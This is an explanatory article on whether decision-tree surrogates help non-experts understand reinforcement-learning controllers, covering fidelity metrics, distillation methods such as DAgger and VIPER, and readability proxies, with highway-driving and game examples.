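# Do interpretable surrogate models help non-experts understand AI controllers? Fidelity metrics and user studies compared

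## AI controllers, surrogate models and the people meant to read them

An AI controller is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action, such as braking, adjusting a drug dose or opening a valve. Engineers often build controllers with reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its internal weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The trained network may perform well, but nobody can understand its decisions by reading its weights, because there are thousands of them or more and no single weight stands for a rule such as "brake when the gap closes".

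One response is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, to the network's behaviour and let people read that instead. The surrogate is usually a decision tree, though researchers also use rules, graphs, equations and small programs. A computer can check how often a surrogate agrees with the network, but only experiments with people can show whether a clinician, a plant operator or a passenger can use it.

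### A car on a three-lane highway

The Farama Foundation's *Highway* documentation describes a driving simulator in which a car travels among other vehicles on a straight road, with four lanes by default. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, used a three-lane version to test how well people could follow a self-driving car's decisions.

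At each decision the controller receives a *state*, which here means the positions and speeds of the car and its neighbours. It then picks one of five *actions*. The Farama Foundation's *Actions* page lists them: move one lane left, move one lane right, speed up, slow down, or do nothing. Simpler routines turn the choice into steering and throttle. A *policy* is the rule that maps every state to an action, written π(s) = a. (Some policies give each action a probability instead.)

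In the default settings, driving at the full speed of 30 metres per second adds 0.4 to the reward at each decision, and this amount falls linearly to zero at 20 metres per second. Driving in the rightmost lane adds 0.1, and a collision subtracts 1. The car decides once a second for 40 seconds, and the total reward over this episode is called the *return*. Ignoring a rescaling step in the simulator, a car that holds 30 metres per second in the right lane collects 40 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 20, and a car stuck behind a lorry at 25 metres per second collects 40 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 12. Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high return, regardless of whether a person can follow it.

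Suppose a network has learned to drive this way. A researcher records its choices in many states and fits a tree with two levels of questions (the tree is invented for illustration):

- Is the car ahead in the same lane less than 30 metres away?
  - Yes. Is the lane to the left clear for 15 metres in front and behind?
    - Yes: move left.
    - No: slow down.
  - No. Is the speed below 30 metres per second?
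    - Yes: speed up.
    - No: do nothing.

A reader starts at the top, answers two questions and arrives at an action. The tree has three questions and four endpoints, or leaves. Because the controller has five actions and a depth-two tree has at most four leaves, every tree of this size omits at least one action. This one omits "move right", so it cannot show whether the network ever returns to the right lane to collect the 0.1 reward.

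### Only a surrogate can misstate the controller

If the engineers discarded the network and let the same tree drive the car, the tree would be a *directly interpretable policy*, meaning that the model people read is also the one that chooses the actions. The tree might drive badly, and readers might misunderstand it, but it would describe the controller accurately because it would be the controller. A surrogate can differ from the network it describes. Researchers fit it by distillation, which means training it on states labelled with the network's actions, and they report its *fidelity*, most often the share of tested states in which the tree and the network choose the same action.

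*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 34 works that build a surrogate of a policy, half of them with decision trees, and 54 that learn an understandable policy from the start. The second count somewhat overstates the work on interpretable policies, since according to the survey at least a dozen of the 54 did not aim at interpretability. One that did, *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022), trains a tree-like driving policy through reinforcement learning and finds earlier attempts to distil deep networks into trees inadequate.

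The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known objection to surrogates in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), where she wrote that explanations of a black box "must be wrong". A surrogate that matched the original everywhere could replace it, so a surrogate that still has an original to explain must disagree with it somewhere. At 90% agreement it is wrong in one case out of ten, and a reader who cannot tell which cases has grounds to doubt every explanation. Anyone looking for errors in such a system also has two models to troubleshoot.

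Rudin also argues that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs while relying on quite different inputs. Her example is a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the data she worked with, so a surrogate could imitate the model fairly well with a rule about race, and a judge who read it would wrongly conclude that the model uses race. Similarly, if a highway driving network slows down in dense traffic, and dense traffic mostly occurred in the left lane, a tree that uses a rule about being in the left lane may score well on fidelity while giving the wrong reason for slowing down. It would also give the wrong action for a car in the left lane of an empty road.

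Rudin wrote mainly about predictions from structured data in criminal justice and healthcare, rather than control, and she reports that simple models often do as well as complex ones there. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, agree that an interpretable model is preferable if all else is equal, but argue that replacing the model in a self-driving car may not be feasible, because it is proprietary or must respond in real time. Speed is a weak objection to a short decision tree, which needs only a few comparisons. Ownership is a better one, because an auditor who receives a finished product cannot insist that it had been built differently. Surrogates therefore remain relevant where somebody else has already built the controller, or where no readable policy performs well enough. Rudin's argument still shows that people reading a surrogate in those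 cases need to know where it fails.

### Who reads, and what for

Gilpin and colleagues describe a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A single explanation is unlikely to serve everyone involved. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger may need to know that the car crashed to save a life, and a court wants the rules behind the decision so that it can assign responsibility.

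Four groups of readers matter for surrogates. *Developers* know machine learning and can run experiments on the network itself. *Domain experts* know the controller's field but little about AI; the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) notes that some authors call them "data experts". *Auditors* examine a system for legal or ethical compliance, often on behalf of a regulator, and look at its record over many cases. *Laypeople* have no training in AI or the controller's field, though they may well rely on the controller, for example as passengers in a self-driving car. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that the formality and accountability that regulators and auditors require may conflict with the simplicity that end-users want.

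These groups are not sharply divided. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose highway driving because most people have driven or ridden in a car, so even participants who knew nothing about machine learning had some idea of sensible driving. Most people would not know how a controller should dose a sedative. Experts are also influenced by the controllers they already use. *Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) cites a 2002 survey of more than 11,000 controllers in the refining, chemical and paper industries, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID control, a feedback formula with three adjustable terms. A plant operator probably judges a decision tree against that formula rather than against a neural network.

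Readers also differ in what they need to do. Some want to *understand the policy*, that is, to be able to say in general what the controller responds to and why. Others need to *predict its next action*. *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies* (Mern, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes one such reader, a security analyst who receives recommendations from an automated system and wants to see the likely course of action before committing to it. Others want to *find faults*, the states in which the controller acts badly.

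Finding faults is the most demanding use of a surrogate, because the reader must know what a good action would have been, which favours domain experts, and the surrogate must reproduce the controller's mistakes as well as its successes. A small tree tends to keep common patterns and drop rare ones. If the network makes a rare and dangerous error, a tree that omits it will make the car look safer than it is.

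### Simulatability

Researchers often use the word "interpretable" without defining it. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) offered a more exact idea, *simulatability*. In the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once. Lipton explains that the person should be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output.

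He also noticed that one action from a decision tree can be much easier to follow than the whole tree. Working out one action means following a single path from the top to a leaf, so a reader answers at most *d* questions in a tree of depth *d*. Understanding the whole model means grasping up to 2^*d* − 1 questions. At depth two, that is two questions against three, but at depth ten it is ten against as many as 1,023. A person could answer every test item about a tree that deep correctly and still have no idea what the policy as a whole does.

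For this reason, Lipton denies that trees, rule lists or linear models are interpretable by nature. A deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He doesn't define "reasonable time". Rudin's rule of thumb, that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, would put the limit for a full tree near depth three. That is a rough guess about what readers can handle, and it can't replace asking them.

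Lipton had supervised learning in mind, where a model makes a single prediction. A controller acts repeatedly, and each action changes the next state. Someone who has memorised all four leaves of the highway tree still cannot say where the car will be in ten seconds without guessing what the traffic will do.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts ways of testing interpretability by how much they involve real people and real tasks.

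*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. A researcher picks a formal stand-in for human understanding, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree, and shows that a method does well on it. This takes few resources, and Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate when earlier experiments with people have already validated the stand-in. Much work on controllers skips that validation. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that they first claim a class of models, such as fuzzy rules or short equations, is interpretable, and then optimise within it.

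In *human-grounded* evaluation, people do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or saying what would have to change for the model to give a different output. In forward simulation, the form most relevant here, they see an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In one such study, by Tambwekar and Gombolay, online participants watched eight-second clips of the simulated car and predicted what it would do next.

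*Application-grounded* evaluation tests an explanation in a real application, with domain experts as participants. For a highway controller, safety engineers might use the tree while deciding whether to approve the car for the road. A shortened or partial version of the task still counts if experts do it. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much an explanation written by a human would have helped with the same task. This is the most direct evidence of whether a surrogate is useful, and also the scarcest.

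### Reading accuracy and prediction accuracy

Forward simulation is ambiguous when there is a surrogate, because a person could be asked to work out the output of either the surrogate tree or the network it approximates. *Reading accuracy* is the share of cases in which the person correctly works out the tree's output. *Prediction accuracy* is the share in which the person's forecast matches what the network does. The two are equal for a directly interpretable policy.

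In a hypothetical highway scene, the car ahead is 20 metres away. The left lane is clear for 15 metres in both directions, but a van 25 metres back in that lane is closing at 10 metres per second. The tree's output is "move left", but the network, whose inputs include the van's speed, slows the car down. A participant who follows the tree answers "move left", which is the correct reading of the tree but the wrong prediction of the network's action. Over ten scenes like this one, the participant would score ten out of ten for reading the tree and zero out of ten for predicting the network. The tree's overall fidelity could still be 95%, because such scenes are rare in ordinary driving.

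The two measures constrain each other, however. Let *r* be reading accuracy and *f* the tree's fidelity on the scenes in the test. Whenever the person reads the tree correctly and the tree matches the network, the prediction is correct, so prediction accuracy is at least *r* + *f* − 1. With *r* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.9, the person correctly predicts at least 70% of the actions. If the person reads the tree perfectly, prediction accuracy equals *f*. But *f* must be measured on the scenes people actually face, because a fidelity score averaged over routine driving doesn't guarantee any minimum prediction accuracy in an emergency.

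Participants can also predict the network correctly without using the surrogate. An experienced driver, for example, might ignore the tree and reason that a careful car would wait for the van. Correct predictions alone therefore do not show that the surrogate helped, so Tambwekar and Gombolay asked each participant for predictions both before and after showing the explanation.

### The claim under test

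Papers that propose readable trees tend to assume that people will understand them because of their form. Mern and colleagues call their surrogate trees "easily human interpretable" and faithful to the original policy, and they support the method with simulated tasks such as planning vaccine deliveries. They acknowledge a trade-off between fidelity and interpretability. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) takes the view that small trees can explain a controller "at one glance", but presents its own trees as a first technical step towards actual explanations.

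Some recent work still treats small size as evidence that a model is comprehensible. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses trees to explain a shield, a component that blocks unsafe actions before a learned controller can take them. The trees do not explain the learned policy itself. The paper calls the result "compact and comprehensible", and its evidence is that the trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield. This shows that the trees are compact, but not that people can understand them.

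The claim to be tested is that a small, faithful surrogate gives people without machine-learning training a usable understanding of the controller. The claim holds only if they can read the tree correctly and what they learn from it matches what the controller does in the situations they care about. To audit the controller, they must also be able to use the tree to see where the controller goes wrong.

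## Technical measurement: how surrogates are built and how fidelity is scored

A fidelity score covers only the states in which researchers compared the surrogate with the network. Choosing different states can produce a different tree and a different score, so readers need to know how the researchers fitted the surrogate and which states they tested it on.

### Behaviour cloning

The simplest way to distil a network is *behaviour cloning*. A researcher lets the network control the system for many episodes, records each state with the network's action, and gives these pairs to a standard decision-tree learning program. The program finds the test on the state that best separates the actions, splits the states by the result, and repeats this on each group until the tree reaches a size limit.

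Training a surrogate on the states the original controller visits works well if the surrogate never has to drive. If it does drive, its first mistake may take it into states unlike any in its training data, where it can make more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a surrogate that errs with probability ε in the states the original visits can make as many as T²ε errors over T decisions. For a highway episode of 40 decisions and an error rate of 1%, the expected number of wrong actions is 40² × 0.01 = 16 in the worst case, compared with 0.4 if errors did not compound.

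Ross and colleagues saw the problem in a kart-racing game, where a simple controller learned to steer from a human player's laps on a track with no barriers. Training on extra laps did not reduce how often the kart fell off. The human's laps were very similar, so they gave the controller little information about recovering from a mistake.

### DAgger: labelling the states that the copy reaches

Their solution was DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

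1. Run the original controller, record its states and actions, and fit a first copy.
2. Let the copy take control, and record the states it reaches, including those it reaches by mistake.
3. Look up what the original controller would have done in each of those states.
4. Add these new pairs to all the earlier ones, fit a new copy, and go back to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, the researcher keeps the copy that performs best in validation. In the kart game, with about 1,000 new examples per round, the copy almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. In a version of *Super Mario Bros.*, the behaviour-cloning copy often got stuck against obstacles, because the planning program it imitated always jumped from further back. DAgger added those stuck positions to the training data, along with the action that would free Mario.

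Ross and colleagues wanted copies that could act as controllers themselves. The benefit of their method is less clear for a tree that people only read. The copy may reach states that the network never visits, and a four-leaf tree may use one leaf to cover them. That leaf doesn't help a passenger predict what the network will do next, but an auditor might want it, since a skid or a faulty sensor could put the network in the same position.

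### VIPER: giving costly mistakes more weight

DAgger treats every disagreement alike. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which adapts DAgger to decision trees and takes account of what a mistake would cost. It uses two quantities:

- V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from state s until the end of the episode if it keeps choosing its own actions.
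- Q(s, a) is the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s and goes back to its own choices afterwards.

If a is the network's own choice, the two are equal. For any other action, V(s) − Q(s, a) is the cost of departing from the network once. VIPER gives each state the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all available actions. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action in that state.

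In an invented example, V is 18 on an empty road, and the worst action, slowing down, reduces the expected total to 17.8. The weight is the difference, 0.2. When the car ahead brakes hard, V is 15 and speeding up reduces it to 5, so the weight is 10. VIPER collects states as DAgger does, then draws a new training sample in which the second state is 50 times as likely to appear as the first. A small tree fitted to this sample will use more of its few questions on braking cars than on empty roads.

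Some networks output only action probabilities, not Q values. For these, Bastani and colleagues replace Q with the logarithm of the probability. The weight is then large wherever the network gives some action a very low probability, which is only an indirect sign that the action would lower the reward.

The weighting made the trees much smaller. In the Atari game *Pong*, with the ball and paddle described by seven numbers, VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes to get a perfect score, while DAgger needed 7,967. To score 20 out of 21, VIPER needed 127 nodes and DAgger needed 3,459. A harder task, controlling a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, required a tree of 9,757 nodes, which scored 4,014 points compared with the network's 4,189.

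Few people would read all 384 questions in a binary tree of 769 nodes. Bastani and colleagues chose trees because software can prove properties of them, not for their readability. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that the rules behind an action in a VIPER tree can always be traced, but that deep trees are not simulatable in Lipton's sense. Smaller trees may be possible without losing performance, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER does not find the best trade-off between size and performance.

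The proofs also apply only to the tree. In a simplified version of *Pong*, the network and a 31-node tree both played perfectly in testing. Verification software then found that the tree could lose if the ball started near the edge of the screen, because the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The network did not have this fault, so anyone who had audited it by reading the tree would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network. Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other faults in the network.

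### The formulas

Let π(s) be the network's action in state s, g(s) the surrogate's action, and n the number of tested states. The usual fidelity score is *action agreement*:

agreement = (1/n) × Σ 1[g(s) = π(s)].

The bracket counts 1 if the two actions are the same and 0 if they differ.

Agreement can be high for trivial reasons. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) distilled a *Ms. Pac-Man* network that chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded states. The resulting tree has one leaf and no questions, and its agreement is 100%. If a highway-driving network does nothing in 90% of states, always choosing "do nothing" scores 90%. A fidelity score therefore means little without the score of a constant guess for comparison.

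Exact agreement is unsuitable for continuous actions such as a steering angle or a drug dose, where two controllers will hardly ever choose exactly the same number. Researchers measure the size of the difference instead, often as the *mean squared error*:

error = (1/n) × Σ (g(s) − π(s))².

Ross and colleagues fitted their kart controller by minimising mean squared error plus a small penalty on large weights, with steering on a scale from −1 to 1. A copy that is always off by 0.1 has a mean squared error of 0.01. So does a copy that is perfect in 99% of states but off by 1 in the rest, for instance because it goes straight where the original turns fully left. The two get the same score even though the second drives off the track while the first is only slightly imprecise.

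The *return gap* compares what the two controllers achieve:

gap = R(π) − R(g),

where R is the expected return when that controller drives. Bastani and colleagues prove that the gap equals T times the average of V(s) − Q(s, g(s)) over the states the surrogate visits. In words, it is the sum of what each departure from the network costs.

Agreement and return can rank two surrogates in opposite orders. In an example by Bastani and colleagues, the original controller walks left along a corridor and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. One copy also walks left but misses the turn and gets nothing. Another walks right and collects a reward almost as large at the other end. Bastani and colleagues call the left-walking copy the worse policy, which is correct if the copy will replace the original. But the left-walking copy is much better for predicting where the original will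 go, because it is wrong in only one place.

"Fidelity" can also refer to matching the network's Q values rather than its actions. In *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning*, Green and Sheppard call a tree faithful if its Q-value estimates are close to the network's, and they separately score how well it plays. Pruning the finished trees improved fidelity or left it nearly unchanged, while the effect on play was mixed or negligible. Because definitions differ, fidelity figures from two papers are comparable only if both used the same formula.

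### An invented example: 97% overall, 25% in emergencies

In an invented example, a network makes 1,000 driving decisions, and a surrogate tree agrees with it in 970 of the states the network visits. Twenty of the states are emergencies, such as a car braking hard ahead, and 15 of the 30 disagreements occur in them.

| States | Number | Agreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 980 | 965 | 98.5% |
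| Emergency | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| All | 1,000 | 970 | 97% |

Someone who understood the tree perfectly would still predict only a quarter of the network's actions in emergencies. The overall score does not show this, because a tree that got every emergency wrong and every routine state right would score 98%, higher than this one.

The return gap might not reveal the tree's emergency errors either. A thousand decisions make up 25 highway episodes of 40 decisions each. If the tree did the driving, and each of its 15 emergency errors led to a collision that subtracted one point and had no other effect, the average return would fall by 15/25 = 0.6, from 20 to 19.4, a drop of 3%. The gap is small because it weights harm only as heavily as the reward function does, and this reward function penalizes collisions lightly. The gap would be larger if a collision also ended the episode.

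Even the 25% is uncertain. If the 20 emergencies were independent samples, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 11% to 47%. To get a useful estimate, the researcher would have to seek out or simulate emergencies rather than wait for them in ordinary driving.

People who want to predict a sequence of actions also need the tree to be right many times in a row. If errors were independent, the chance that 50 successive actions all matched would be 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. At the routine rate of 98.5%, it would be about 46%. In an emergency lasting three decisions, the chance that all three matched would be less than 2%. These are rough estimates, because real errors tend to cluster.

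### The 2020 framework for comparing surrogates

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed judging surrogate controllers by several measures together: average return, action agreement, the number of adjustable parameters, and a new measure of value error. To compute the value error, they start the network and the surrogate from the same states, let each run to the end of the episode, and compare the total rewards:

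value error = √[(1/m) × Σ (V_π(s) − V_g(s))²] ÷ max |V_g(s)|.

Here m is the number of starting states, and V_π and V_g are the totals for the network and the surrogate. The value error shows whether the two controllers do equally well from the same starting states, which an average return can hide. It does not show whether they take the same actions.

Dahlin and colleagues fitted their surrogates by behaviour cloning and left DAgger for later work. The first test was Mountain Car, in which a weak car must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The surrogates were ordinary decision trees and "soft" trees, which weigh all the inputs at every node and give a probability of branching each way. For the ordinary trees, agreement rose steadily from depth two to depth nine, and from depth seven they earned about as much return as the network or slightly more. For the soft trees,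 agreement peaked at depth five and fell at greater depths. Value error barely changed with depth, and they concluded that agreement was the better predictor of return in this task.

But in Cart-Pole, where the controller must keep a pole upright on a moving cart, Dahlin and colleagues found no obvious link between agreement and return among the soft trees. A likely reason, which they suggest themselves, is the choice of test states. They measured agreement on an even grid that covered cart positions from −2.4 to 2.4, although every episode starts within 0.05 of the centre and a good controller may rarely stray far. Much of the score probably came from states that the network hardly ever visits. A grid includes rare states but counts them as heavily as common ones, which is the opposite weakness to that of recorded driving.

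The third test was a racing game in which the controller receives a 96 × 96 greyscale image and chooses among 12 actions. On single tracks, trees of depth 16 or more agreed almost perfectly with the network. For a network trained on three tracks, agreement passed 99% at depth 20. The test was easy in that the car always started from the same point and the researchers split the recorded frames at random into training and validation sets, so many validation frames were probably near-copies of training frames. The trees also make poor explanations, because each question concerns the brightness of one pixel and a reader would have to follow as many as 20 such questions to reach an action.

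### Recent figures from ReShap

Qian and colleagues distilled networks for two Atari games and for Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft must land softly between two flags. They trained the networks with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN, PPO and A2C. They recorded up to 1,000 episodes per network and used behaviour cloning to fit three kinds of surrogate to the states each network had visited. The surrogates were decision trees, *logistic regression*, which gives every action a weighted score and picks the most likely one, and *linear regression*, which calculates a single number and rounds it to the nearest action number.

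The table shows each surrogate's return as a percentage of the network's. It omits the A2C networks for the Atari games, which always chose the same action.

| Task and algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| *Road Runner*, PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
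| *Road Runner*, DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

Linear regression fails because action numbers are only labels. In Lunar Lander, 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine. When left and right are equally likely, the regression averages 1 and 3 to get 2, which fires the main engine.

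The last row is the most informative. The tree agreed with the DQN network in 78% of states, and logistic regression agreed with it in 73%. But the tree earned less than half the network's return, while logistic regression earned almost twice the network's. Qian and colleagues conclude that return should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That makes sense for choosing a controller, but fidelity should come first when explaining one, because a surrogate that lands much better than the network cannot show readers why the network lands badly. Both surrogates disagree with the network in more than a fifth of states, so neither is a good guide to it.

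Qian and colleagues also cut their printed trees to depth three to keep the diagrams legible, but they report fidelity and return for the full trees. Readers therefore don't know how faithful the printed trees are. In the Atari games, the trees use 16 unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. A reader can check whether "feature 13" is below 0.81 without learning anything about ghosts or pellets, which also affects what the researchers' study with 50 participants can show.

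### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

A simple surrogate usually loses some fidelity, but it can regain it by describing the network's behaviour over a smaller region of inputs. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) calls the size of this region the surrogate's *coverage*. The paper studies small classifiers rather than controllers. In one illustration, a decision tree of depth five with seven leaves matches 92% of a black box's outputs over the whole input range. Over a smaller region, a tree of the same size could match more, or a smaller tree could match as much.

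The highway tree could be restricted in the same way. A separate tree for states where the car ahead is less than 30 metres away could use all its leaves on braking and changing lanes, and its makers could report fidelity for those states alone. The reader would then have to know which tree applies in a given state.

Narrowing the region can also change the explanation. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted simple weighted formulas within circles of different sizes around one chosen point. One input had a positive weight in the largest circle, meaning that higher values made the outcome more likely, but a negative weight in the smaller circles. Each formula summarized only its own region, so a person who saw just one could get the input's effect in another region backwards.

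Mern and colleagues apply the idea of a smaller region to AI controllers, using local policy trees that cover only what can happen from the current state onward. To build a tree, they start many simulated runs from that state and let the network choose the first action. Chance events soon make the runs differ. At each later step, they group the runs by the action the network would take and draw a branch for each group, labelled with the probability of reaching it. If that would make too many branches, they move the runs with rarer actions to the branch whose action is closest to the network's choice, for instance in estimated value.

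A local policy tree forecasts what the controller will probably do next. For example, it may show that the controller will probably scan this part of the computer network, scan it again, and clean a machine if the scan finds malware. An ordinary decision tree leaves out these later developments, but a local policy tree needs a good simulator, and each new situation requires a new tree.

The tree can also leave out rare events. In the standard settings of their grid-world experiment, Mern and colleagues used 1,000 runs and did not extend any branch reached by fewer than 250 of them. If an emergency occurs in 2% of runs, the tree may show the first response to it or merge it into a more common branch, but it will not show what happens afterwards.

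They tested the trees by return. In the grid world, where an agent must reach a goal and avoid traps, using the tree reduced return by 4.4% in the standard settings and did not reduce it when moves had no random element. In a vaccine-planning task, the loss was 1.6%, against 23% for LIME, an established method that fits a simple formula around a single point. The tree only limited the options, and the original policy chose among them. In the grid world, the original policy also took over completely once the tree ended, which happened sooner with shallower trees. This probably explains why trees limited to depth three lost only 1.3%, less than those allowed to reach depth ten. These figures show how little the tree restricts the original policy, but not how often a person who relied on the tree's forecast would be right.

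The network being copied also affects how good a surrogate can be. Green and Sheppard trained pairs of networks to similar scores and found that the surrogate usually played better when it copied the network that was more robust to noisy observations. An erratic network may need a larger tree, or a narrower one, to reach the same fidelity.

### Matching a model and capturing the task

People often read a surrogate to learn about the task as well as the network. An engineer might read a driving controller's surrogate tree to learn what makes a lane change safe. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) tested whether a faithful surrogate captures what makes a network good at its task. The study used regression networks, which predict a number such as a house price, and did not include controllers.

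Eshbaugh trained a network on real data to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions. The surrogate matched those predictions closely, with an R² (the share of variation a model accounts for) of 0.92. Against the real costs, the network scored 0.87 and the surrogate only 0.67, which was lower than the 0.78 for a linear formula fitted directly to the data.

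The size of that difference may be specific to this network. If all the formulas are least-squares fits to the same data, the figures imply that a linear correction could have removed about 85% of the network's squared error. A network without that correctable error would have produced a surrogate about as accurate as the simple model, but the surrogate would still have missed what made the network better than a straight line.

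A second experiment tested the models outside their training conditions. Eshbaugh trained a network on California house prices using only areas in the middle 80% of incomes. The linear surrogate's price predictions were clearly worse than the network's in those areas but better in the richest tenth, because the network's predictions had deteriorated there. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both groups, so it did not reflect this change.

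Control has a similar problem. A surrogate tree can match a driving network's actions on every empty road but miss the few manoeuvres that make the network better than a simple rule. An engineer who studied that tree would learn how the network drives on empty roads but not how it performs those manoeuvres.

None of these scores addresses Rudin's concern that a surrogate can match a network's outputs while relying on different inputs. Qian and colleagues' SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributes to the network's choice, allow a partial check. In Lunar Lander, the most influential input was vertical speed, which is also the first input tested in the tree for the PPO network. This is some evidence that the tree and the network rely on the same input, although SHAP values are themselves estimates. A more direct test would change one input at a time and check whether the network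 and the tree still choose the same action.

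## Readability scores computed without people

Return and fidelity measure how a surrogate behaves, not how hard it is to read, so a tree with 10,000 nodes can do well on both. An experiment with people could measure readability, but Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, point to the time, ethical requirements and variety of participants needed. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, add that policies written as programs call for participants who know both the task and programming. The result also applies only to the audience tested, since a tree that process engineers follow easily may confuse nurses. And a developer with thousands of candidate trees can't run an experiment on each.

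A proxy metric is a number that a computer calculates to replace an experiment with people. Doshi-Velez and Kim's condition still applies, so researchers must first show in a study with people that the number tracks understanding. Few proxies used for controllers have met this condition.

### Counting nodes and leaves

The simplest proxy for a tree's readability is its size. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measure size by the number of leaves. They distilled networks for ten control tasks into trees of up to 1,024 leaves and pruned them in three ways. One method limits the depth, and another stops splitting a branch once a single action dominates it. The third runs the tree, counts how often it visits each node, and deletes the least visited nodes as long as the return stays above a set minimum.

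The minimum allowed return changes as the tree shrinks, because the per-step limit is based on the current tree's return. Suppose the original tree earns 200 points, and the settings allow a loss of 5% per step and 20% overall. The first deletion must leave at least 190 points. If it leaves 192, the next must leave at least 182.4. Further deletions can lower the return gradually, but not below 160.

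This third method did best in most tasks. In a version of Lunar Lander with continuous engine power, it cut a tree from 1,024 leaves to 32. The average return fell from 236.5 to 206.4, still above the 200 points needed to solve the task. The return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank, since a tree with 116 leaves had a return of only 137.9.

No people took part. Ringer and Tokic acknowledge that user studies are still necessary, and that a larger tree with clearly understandable attributes could be easier to read than a smaller one. They also write that studies with human subjects have consistently found trees more interpretable than neural policies. But the two works they cite are a 2014 article by Freitas with "position paper" in its title and an essay by Lipton that reports no experiment.

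Their method also checks return rather than agreement with the network, so a pruned tree may control well but explain the network poorly. Even before pruning, the tree earned 233 points in the standard Lunar Lander task, while the network earned 149. Deleting rarely visited nodes makes the tree even less useful to an auditor, because it can remove the branches that handle rare emergencies. The floor on return protects such a branch only if deleting it lowers the return enough.

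### Running time and file size

Kohler and colleagues object to node counts because a reader who wants one action follows only one path through the tree. They propose two proxies, one for each of the tasks that Lipton distinguished. They use the time a computer needs to choose one action, in seconds, to estimate how hard it is to work out that action by hand, and the policy's size, in bytes, to estimate how hard it is to read the whole policy.

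They applied both to about 40,000 policies, which they produced by using behaviour cloning, DAgger and VIPER to simplify networks that other researchers had trained. Roughly 35,000 were for classic control problems such as Mountain Car, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. There were 15 kinds of policy in four families: linear formulas, ordinary decision trees, oblique trees (which test a weighted sum of inputs at each node) and small neural networks.

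Raw measurements would have been misleading, because a program can run a neural network with a single command that hides thousands of multiplications, and specialised software may make those multiplications very fast. Kohler and colleagues therefore "unfold" every policy, rewriting it as plain Python code that spells out every operation and performs them one at a time.

Their example is a linear policy for Mountain Car. The folded version is one line that asks a stored model for an action. The unfolded version calculates three scores from the car's position *p* and velocity *v*:

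- push left: 0.969*p* − 30.830*v* + 0.575
- do nothing: −0.205*p* + 22.592*v* − 0.63
- push right: −0.763*p* + 8.237*v* + 0.054

The policy takes the action with the highest score. If the car is at −0.5 and rolling left at 0.03 per step, the scores are about 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so the policy pushes left. Choosing the action takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions, and two comparisons.

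Before unfolding, policies of the same family got almost the same scores even when one had many more parameters than another. After unfolding, their scores differed, and the ranking of the families depended on the proxy. Trees were more interpretable than neural networks when measured by running time, but a neural network could score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters when measured by size.

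Every question in a tree adds to the size of its file, even though choosing a single action uses only a few of them. A small neural network may have a shorter file, but it uses nearly all of its weights for each action.

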